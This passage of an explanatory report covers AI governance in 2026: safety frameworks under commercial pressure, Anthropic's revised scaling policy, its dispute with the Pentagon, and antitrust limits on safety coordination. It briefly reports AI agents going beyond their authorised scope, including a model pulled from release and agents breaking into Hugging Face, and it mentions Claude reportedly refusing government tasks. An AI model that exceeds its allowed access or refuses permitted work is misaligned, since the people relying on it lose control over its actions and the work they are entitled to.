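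The principles are not binding. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that they explicitly do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. A company that supports prudence at the frontier can therefore decide for itself whether releasing a model is prudent. The Seoul commitments of 2024, by contrast, required companies to publish their thresholds.

The clause closest to a legal rule is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Suppose a hospital connects an AI agent to its patient records, and the agent publishes some of them. The hospital could argue that the developer knew the agent sometimes exceeded its instructions, and the developer could reply that the hospital gave the agent too much access. Under the principle, both bear some responsibility, but a court would need another basis for deciding how much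 each should pay.

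## When demand for AI pulls against safety commitments

The Dumfries House Principles call for AI developers to be prudent, but developers earn more when they release better models sooner. Governments face a similar conflict, because they buy and promote the systems that their own institutes examine.

Business use of frontier models is growing quickly. OpenAI's economic research, which Newsroom America summarised on 2 December 2026, found that weekly requests to these models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November, or about 20% a month. This excludes any growth in the number of users. OpenAI also linked better benchmark results to faster growth in use. It has an interest in this finding because it sells the models, but if the link is real, a company that delays a better model loses business for as long as the delay lasts. Single customers can also be very large.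 Anthropic (2026) announced an alliance with the accounting firm KPMG that makes its Claude models available to more than 276,000 employees.

Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

Safety work also uses resources that a company could sell. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% to its computing needs. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that extra computing power to serve customers.

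### Clauses about competitors

Some frontier safety frameworks explicitly allow for this pressure. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI can do this only if the overall level of risk does not increase. OpenAI added the clause shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

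If OpenAI's model refuses to write malware and a competitor releases an equally capable model that doesn't, criminals can use the competitor's model, so relaxing OpenAI's refusals would add little harm. This reasoning depends on the models being close substitutes. If the competitor's model is slightly worse at writing malware, or the competitor closes criminals' accounts quickly, OpenAI's refusals still prevent attacks. OpenAI would have to assess these differences in a product it did not build, while losing customers to that product.

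The clause could also deter careless releases. A company that drops its safeguards to gain an advantage gains less if its rivals can drop theirs too. But the public bears much of the harm when they do. If three companies have such a clause, one weak release can lower the requirements at the other two, and each of those two can truthfully argue that it added little to the existing risk. By the time the first company repairs its model, the other two models may have become the new baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak ratings have a similar weakness.

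OpenAI may change the clause. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the first version, from September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The pledge did not depend on what other companies did.

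Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

The difference is clearest for a model that could help an expert team build a biological weapon far worse than COVID-19. Version 3.0 recommended that every developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak such a model or cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic itself promised to use protections at least as strong as those it already used against less skilled attackers, apply them to more kinds of request, and give governments policy recommendations.

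The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs, as far as it can tell |
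| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise resembles the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, in which the leader waits until either safety or its rival catches up. The table leaves out what is probably the most common situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. The policy ties this term to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, so a model that is dangerous only because it can help with weapons would not qualify.

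Anthropic later added that it remains free to pause even where the table does not apply. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This may well be sincere, but a competitor deciding whether to hold back cannot rely on it as it could have relied on a promise.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds were much harder to apply than expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

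The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they moved slowly and put competitiveness and growth first.

One company may not be able to meet the highest safety requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

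The policy describes a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

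#### The critics' answer

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. They asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

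Anthropic's own account of the policy's successes supports this objection. The company credits the first version with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If competitors copy a company's strict rule, they may also copy its decision to relax that rule, or at least feel less pressure to keep their own.

Anthropic is right that a lone pause may achieve little if other companies quickly reach the same capabilities, but the pledge was valuable partly because it didn't depend on what those companies did. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can rarely be sure how good a competitor's safeguards are, so it will often have to judge for itself whether a conditional promise applies. It has a commercial reason to decide that the promise doesn't apply. The promises would be more credible if an outside body determined when the conditions held, and Anthropic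 itself says that third parties should ideally judge developers' safety arguments.

The rewrite also added requirements that Anthropic publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside reviewers, and have a third party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's procedures. These measures help outsiders see dangers, but they do not require the company to deal with those dangers before proceeding.

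### Releases that companies gave up

Safety concerns sometimes outweigh commercial pressure. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

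This was a real sacrifice, but probably smaller than it first appears. OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so its customers already had a new flagship model. The fault was also bad for business, because a company that asks an AI agent to update a spreadsheet doesn't want it to log in to other systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months before, and another intrusion could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits. A harder test would be a model that works well for its customers and endangers only other people, for example by helping a few users with a pathogen.

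Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

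Anthropic chose this delay nine months after dropping its pledge and less than two weeks after its shares began trading, so a company can evidently hold back without a rule requiring it to. But its competitors could not have planned on the delay, because Anthropic had not promised it in its policy. Such delays can reduce the danger from one company's model without solving the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

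### The argument that adoption makes AI safer

Some people in the industry think commercial success and safety support each other. Revenue pays for security, monitoring and research, and wide use exposes faults that a company's own tests miss. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. For example, a hospital can use a capable model to find weaknesses in its software before criminals do.

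Amodei also describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes careful practices attractive to others. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices.

Learning from use works best when faults are frequent, visible and reversible. If a customer service chatbot invents refund policies, thousands of conversations will soon reveal the problem, and the company can correct it. But a model that helps one person make a pathogen could do irreparable harm before anyone notices the fault. The intrusions of 2026 also weaken the argument for learning from use. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's first three breaches happened during evaluations, so wider sales would not have prevented them.

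Revenue can pay for better safeguards, but also for larger models that need them. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can influence its competitors without leading, though less strongly. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic's approach encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He also doubts Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't.

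### Governments as customers

The US government became a customer of the main developers at token prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each supply their AI products to agencies for $1. Google soon offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency. A company can afford such prices if agencies come to depend on its product and later pay more for it.

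Military work has been more valuable. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's Claude soon ran on classified military systems. The US reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

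On 29 September 2026, the day he signed the White House Accord, President Trump ordered a new version of America.gov, a website where people can use an AI chatbot to find federal information and services. Crowell & Moring reports that the order covers online public services with more than 100,000 users a year, but not tax filing, military services or the intelligence agencies. The law firm expects technology companies to get new contracts as agencies connect their services to the site.

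The programme requires suppliers to keep no data, which protects people who ask about their benefits or immigration status. This rule also limits what a developer can learn from mistakes. If the chatbot tells a veteran that she doesn't qualify for a benefit when she does, the developer may have no record of the conversation, and someone else would have to report the fault. Developers will therefore learn of fewer faults from wide use of this site than the argument for adoption assumes.

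Dependence on a supplier also makes a safety finding more disruptive for the government. If CAISI discovered a serious fault in a model that dozens of agencies used every day, taking it offline would interrupt their work. Officials would have a reason to prefer a quick patch, or to hope the fault was minor.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

The government's influence as a customer was clearest when Anthropic refused its terms. The company's contracts restricted the military's use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove those restrictions. CEO Dario Amodei refused, and Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security.

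In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Such a designation lets the government stop contractors from using a company's products in their work for it. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
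| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit |
| Ruling | August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. They wanted to make a "public example" of the company and gave no basis for believing it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

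The judges in Washington considered a different question, whether the second law requires a bad motive. The majority held that it doesn't. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as accepting that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but finding that the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use this ability to stop the model from doing work the department considered necessary and authorised by contract.

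The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved these problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

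The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November. Morse expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The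 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### What a developer risks by refusing

A developer that refuses a government's terms can expect to lose the contract, and the dispute shows that it may also lose business with other companies. Suppose an aircraft maker has 5,000 engineers who use Claude, and 1,000 of them work on military projects. The company would have to keep Claude out of those projects and be able to prove it. Buying another model for all 5,000 might be simpler, and Anthropic would then lose 4,000 users who do no military work.

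Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business and damaged its reputation, though no court has confirmed its estimate. The company still completed its record share sale in November, so with its many private customers it could afford the refusal. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might not have survived it.

A military cannot plan an operation around a tool that may refuse an order, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company's executives decide which lawful uses of AI are acceptable. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but weaker reasons to stop its contractors from using Claude, unless having Claude in a contractor's systems creates a separate danger. The majority thought it did, while Judge Lin found no stated basis for expecting sabotage.

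The majority's reasoning could also affect ordinary safety measures. Developers build in filters that block help with cyberattacks, for example, and a military hacking unit might want them removed. If any built-in restriction can make a supplier a risk, developers that sell to the Pentagon have a reason to keep their restrictions weak or let officials set them. Each company also knows that if it refuses the terms of a contract, a rival can accept them and win it. Developers could better resist this pressure by agreeing on shared limits, but jointly refusing to supply a customer might break competition law.

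### Examiners and buyers in one government

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it does not answer to the Defense Department. But other agencies take part in its evaluations, and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, decides which models the June order covers. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, is building the government's new system for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic may therefore have to report its failures to a senior official of the department it is suing.

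These ties could make officials too lenient towards a supplier whose model the armed forces rely on, or too harsh towards one that has refused their terms. There is no public evidence that CAISI has changed a test result for either reason, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if it had, since CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The removal of its director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, suggests that political disputes can at least affect who runs the tests.

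The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress divided these tasks between two agencies in 1974. CAISI could get some of the same protection from a budget set in law, a director with a fixed term, and a duty to send its findings to Congress as well as the White House. It would still need classified information and experts from the security agencies, so complete separation is probably impossible.

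A government can also use its purchases to support testing. If federal agencies bought only models that CAISI had examined, developers would have a commercial reason to submit them and to leave enough time to fix any problems. A customer preference like this could make waiting worthwhile in the two-company game. The threat to buy elsewhere matters less when an agency pays only $1, but a company that hopes for larger contracts later would still take it seriously.

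## What competition law allows

A developer that delays a model or refuses a customer on its own rarely has to worry about competition law, but an agreement between two developers to do the same can be illegal, even if both are sincerely worried about safety. In the two-company game, both do better if they agree to wait, but competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making agreements that benefit them at their customers' expense.

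### How American law judges an agreement between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts have developed two ways of judging agreements:

- Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are normally unlawful in themselves, or "illegal per se". The court does not consider the companies' reasons.
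- Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". They weigh the benefits for competition against the harm.

Suppose two AI companies agree not to sell a new coding model before June. If the agreement is illegal per se, a customer who sues has to prove that it existed and caused a loss. Under the rule of reason, the customer must also show that the agreement harmed competition, and the companies can defend it by pointing to its benefits.

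Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreed pause takes the form of a limit on output. He quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits without further inquiry. The Court weighed the effects in that case because college teams need common rules to have a sport at all, but it still ruled against the NCAA. AI companies would have trouble using this argument, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

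Losing a case is expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. If a slowdown cost two million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the loss would be $24 million and the award would be $72 million. The plaintiffs could collect the full award from any one of the companies. State attorneys general can also sue when the federal government chooses not to. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court discourages even cooperation that a judge might eventually allow.

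### Whether safety is a defence

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not justify their ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

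Companies can argue that an agreement makes competition work better. For example, a shared test helps customers compare models, and a warning about a jailbreak helps a rival improve its product. An agreement to slow AI development is much harder to defend this way, because it depends on the claim that fast competition is too dangerous.

Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a safety test. The possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not parties to any sale. But the engineers also claimed to be protecting outsiders, such as the people who would drive over a badly designed bridge. The two cases differ mainly in scale, and it is hard to predict how much weight a judge would give that difference.

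### Warnings, tests and research

No court has ruled on the five kinds of coordination below, but these principles suggest roughly the following order of risk under American law.

| What the companies agree to do | Likely risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Low | The information is technical, and each company still decides what to sell |
| Do safety research together | Fairly low | The research can produce knowledge that no company would pay for alone |
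| Adopt a common test | Fairly low, if the test is open and optional | Customers can compare products, but a biased test could shut out rivals |
| Release no model below a common standard | High | The agreement limits what customers can buy |
| Slow down training | Very high | The agreement directly limits innovation and future products |

Sharing vulnerabilities has the clearest official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The jailbreak reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange fit this reasoning well, especially since recipients may use them only for safety and security. But the statement describes how the agencies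 intend to enforce the law, so it does not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection by exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption does not cover exchanges about prices or future competitive plans. In early December 2026, the act was due to expire on the 11th. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the defence bill passed by the House would extend it through 2035. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reported that the draft Great American AI Act would also renew these protections.

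Because the act focuses on cybersecurity, it probably covers sharing a jailbreak that gets a model to write malware, but probably not a finding that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen. Warnings about dangerous capabilities therefore have weaker legal protection. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold these warnings, which may reveal what they are about to sell.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would fill much of this gap. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence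 bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether that exemption survived later negotiations. Congress was still preparing to release the final package in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

Joint research, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* recommended in 2025, has had some statutory protection since 1984. Under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying research venture by its effects on competition. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not triple that amount. The act could cover several developers studying together how to detect deceptive models. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, so it would not protect an agreement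 within a joint safety project to slow their separate work on capabilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each would access the other's models through the ordinary API, and neither would keep the other's data. The legal risk is fairly low under these terms because the models are already on sale and the companies would share little secret information. Elon Musk's proposal that competitors test each other's models before release is riskier. The testers would learn a rival's plans, and if a release required their approval, competitors would in effect jointly control what customers can buy.

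Common tests have narrower legal protection. A 2004 amendment to the research act extended the same benefits to standards bodies with open procedures, balanced interests and a right of appeal, but not to the companies that take part in them. The Frontier Model Forum would probably have trouble qualifying, because the six companies that fund it also govern it.

Courts have good reason to look at who writes a standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed a meeting of a fire safety association to keep plastic electrical conduit out of a widely used building code. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but they also made the competing steel conduit. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. Large AI developers could similarly shut out smaller competitors by making certification depend on a $10 million evaluation when a $100,000 one would find the same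 dangers.

### Release standards and slowdowns

The legal risk rises sharply when a test result determines whether a company may sell its model. Felstead analyses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that works as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
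4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

A company that decides for itself whether to pause runs little legal risk, because it has made no agreement, but it has no assurance that its rivals will pause too. A contract between the companies would provide that assurance, but a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output. Felstead considers a third arrangement more defensible, in which each company separately hires the same auditor and the auditor triggers the pauses. Even then, a failure at one company would stop work at another, so a court might see the separate contracts as one agreement.

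Commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. The Seoul commitments of 2024 avoid much of this problem by letting each company choose its own threshold. Competition law may be one reason companies have been slow to agree on a common threshold, though they also have obvious commercial reasons.

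An agreement to slow training carries the most legal risk, since it could delay every later product. The closest American precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department sued four carmakers and their trade association for agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as joint research. AI developers would have a much better public argument, because they would be delaying a technology that might cause harm rather than one that would have reduced it. But the carmakers settled, so no court decided how the law should treat an agreement to slow innovation.

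### What a government can authorise

A government request does not make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not give the companies immunity. The White House Accord asks its signatories to meet and develop standards, but any agreements they make at those meetings remain subject to antitrust law. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic could each safely accept the NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research on its own, but an agreement between them on how long to stop would be subject to antitrust law.

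Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. General guidance would also help, but the department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry into new ones, and according to Felstead, several submissions asked for protection for safety cooperation between AI companies. Neither a letter nor new guidelines would prevent private lawsuits, so a waiver from the executive branch alone would leave much of the legal risk in place.

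Congress could remove the antitrust risk. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The Attorney General and the FTC must monitor these agreements, which makes it harder for companies to add terms that only raise their profits. It is uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify.

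Felstead thought the simplest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring with each other. He did not expect such a law soon.

### European and British law

The European Union's competition rules explicitly cover agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The case did not involve prices, so AI developers could not assume that a pact on the pace of research would escape the rules. They could seek an exemption if the agreement brought benefits that consumers shared, went no further than necessary and left enough competition. British law has a similar prohibition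 and exemption, and both systems allow fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. An American waiver would not protect a company in either place. In September 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support a slower pace, according to Fladgate, but this did not change the law.

### The waiver dispute of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower progress in frontier AI. He wrote that the US government did not have to join the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

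OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that the work could start before Congress or regulators granted any exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety. He cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

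Amodei and OpenAI may both be right, because "safety" can refer to very different agreements. Companies can probably discuss jailbreaks and test methods without a waiver, but they probably can't agree on how fast to train their next models. Asianet Newsable reported that Bloomberg understood the three companies' talks to be about safety cooperation rather than a slowdown. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. However, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described AI companies as seeking a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Such an exemption would go far beyond the conversations Amodei had mentioned.

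FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and that an exemption would further protect the established ones, and said the combination "sounds like moat digging". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

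Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the waiver request a ruse.

Suspicion of coordination is reasonable when companies want to set common release standards or slow development, since either could protect their position. It is a weaker objection to sharing warnings about pathogens, which does not raise a newcomer's costs. An exemption from competition law could require companies to admit any developer that faces the same danger. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing channel would not yet meet that condition, because the agreement behind it covers only members.

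Ferguson had already praised competition between developers in August, calling it "pretty ferocious" and pointing to their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An official who treats frequent releases as evidence of a healthy market would probably see an agreement to release less often as harmful. The Justice Department, which shares antitrust enforcement with the FTC, announced an AI task force in November, but the National Law Review's list of the task force's six aims does not include antitrust relief.

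#### The FTC's separate inquiry

The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

This inquiry concerns consumer protection rules, which a company can break without talking to a rival. For example, it might tell customers that its agents always stay within their instructions when its own tests show that they often don't. An antitrust waiver would not protect it from that charge, nor would proof of the deception show that it had conspired with competitors.

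### The first lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (named in the case as SpaceXAI) in a federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs, who are suing on behalf of paying subscribers across the country, argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

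The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and cites no leaked emails or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. Executives may therefore become more reluctant to ask publicly whether a safety agreement is legal.

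Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the plaintiffs have to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Similar behaviour is not enough, because competitors often reach the same decision independently. Four executives can each think that development is too fast without promising each other anything. Lehane's confirmation that the companies had been meeting helps the plaintiffs more than the public endorsements do, but the meetings may have dealt only with lawful safety work. The plaintiffs might also point to Anthropic's six-week training delay in November, but Anthropic could answer that it chose the delay alone and that its rivals made no matching promise.

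The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it dismisses the case for lack of an agreement, the larger questions would stay open. No American court has decided whether an agreed AI pause is illegal per se, whether the risk of a catastrophe can justify one, or whether separate contracts with a shared auditor count as an agreement between the companies.

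## Plans for an industry standards authority and a slower pace

A private agreement to hold back models could lead to legal action against AI developers, so most plans for common rules give a government a role. By mid-July 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had each published such a plan. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to set the terms, Axios reported, but they disagreed about who should have final authority.

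By September their companies were preparing a standards body with no government role, and Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down.

### Who would decide

Each man borrowed from an existing regulator.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | The US Federal Aviation Administration | FINRA, which regulates American brokers | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
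| Who holds the power | A federal agency | A standards body that industry funds and the federal government oversees | A US-led international forum |
| What it could do | Block a release from its first day | Review models before release, at first only when companies volunteer them | Certify countries, companies and safety standards, with access to frontier models and markets as the reward |

The three proposals would work differently if testers discovered, two weeks before a launch, that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Amodei's agency could order the developer to wait. While its reviews were voluntary, Hassabis's body could only report the danger. Once developers had to pass a review to deploy in the United States, a developer that released the model without passing would lose the American market. Altman's forum would probably act more slowly, since cutting off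 a country or a company takes negotiation, but it could put pressure on developers that don't sell in the United States.

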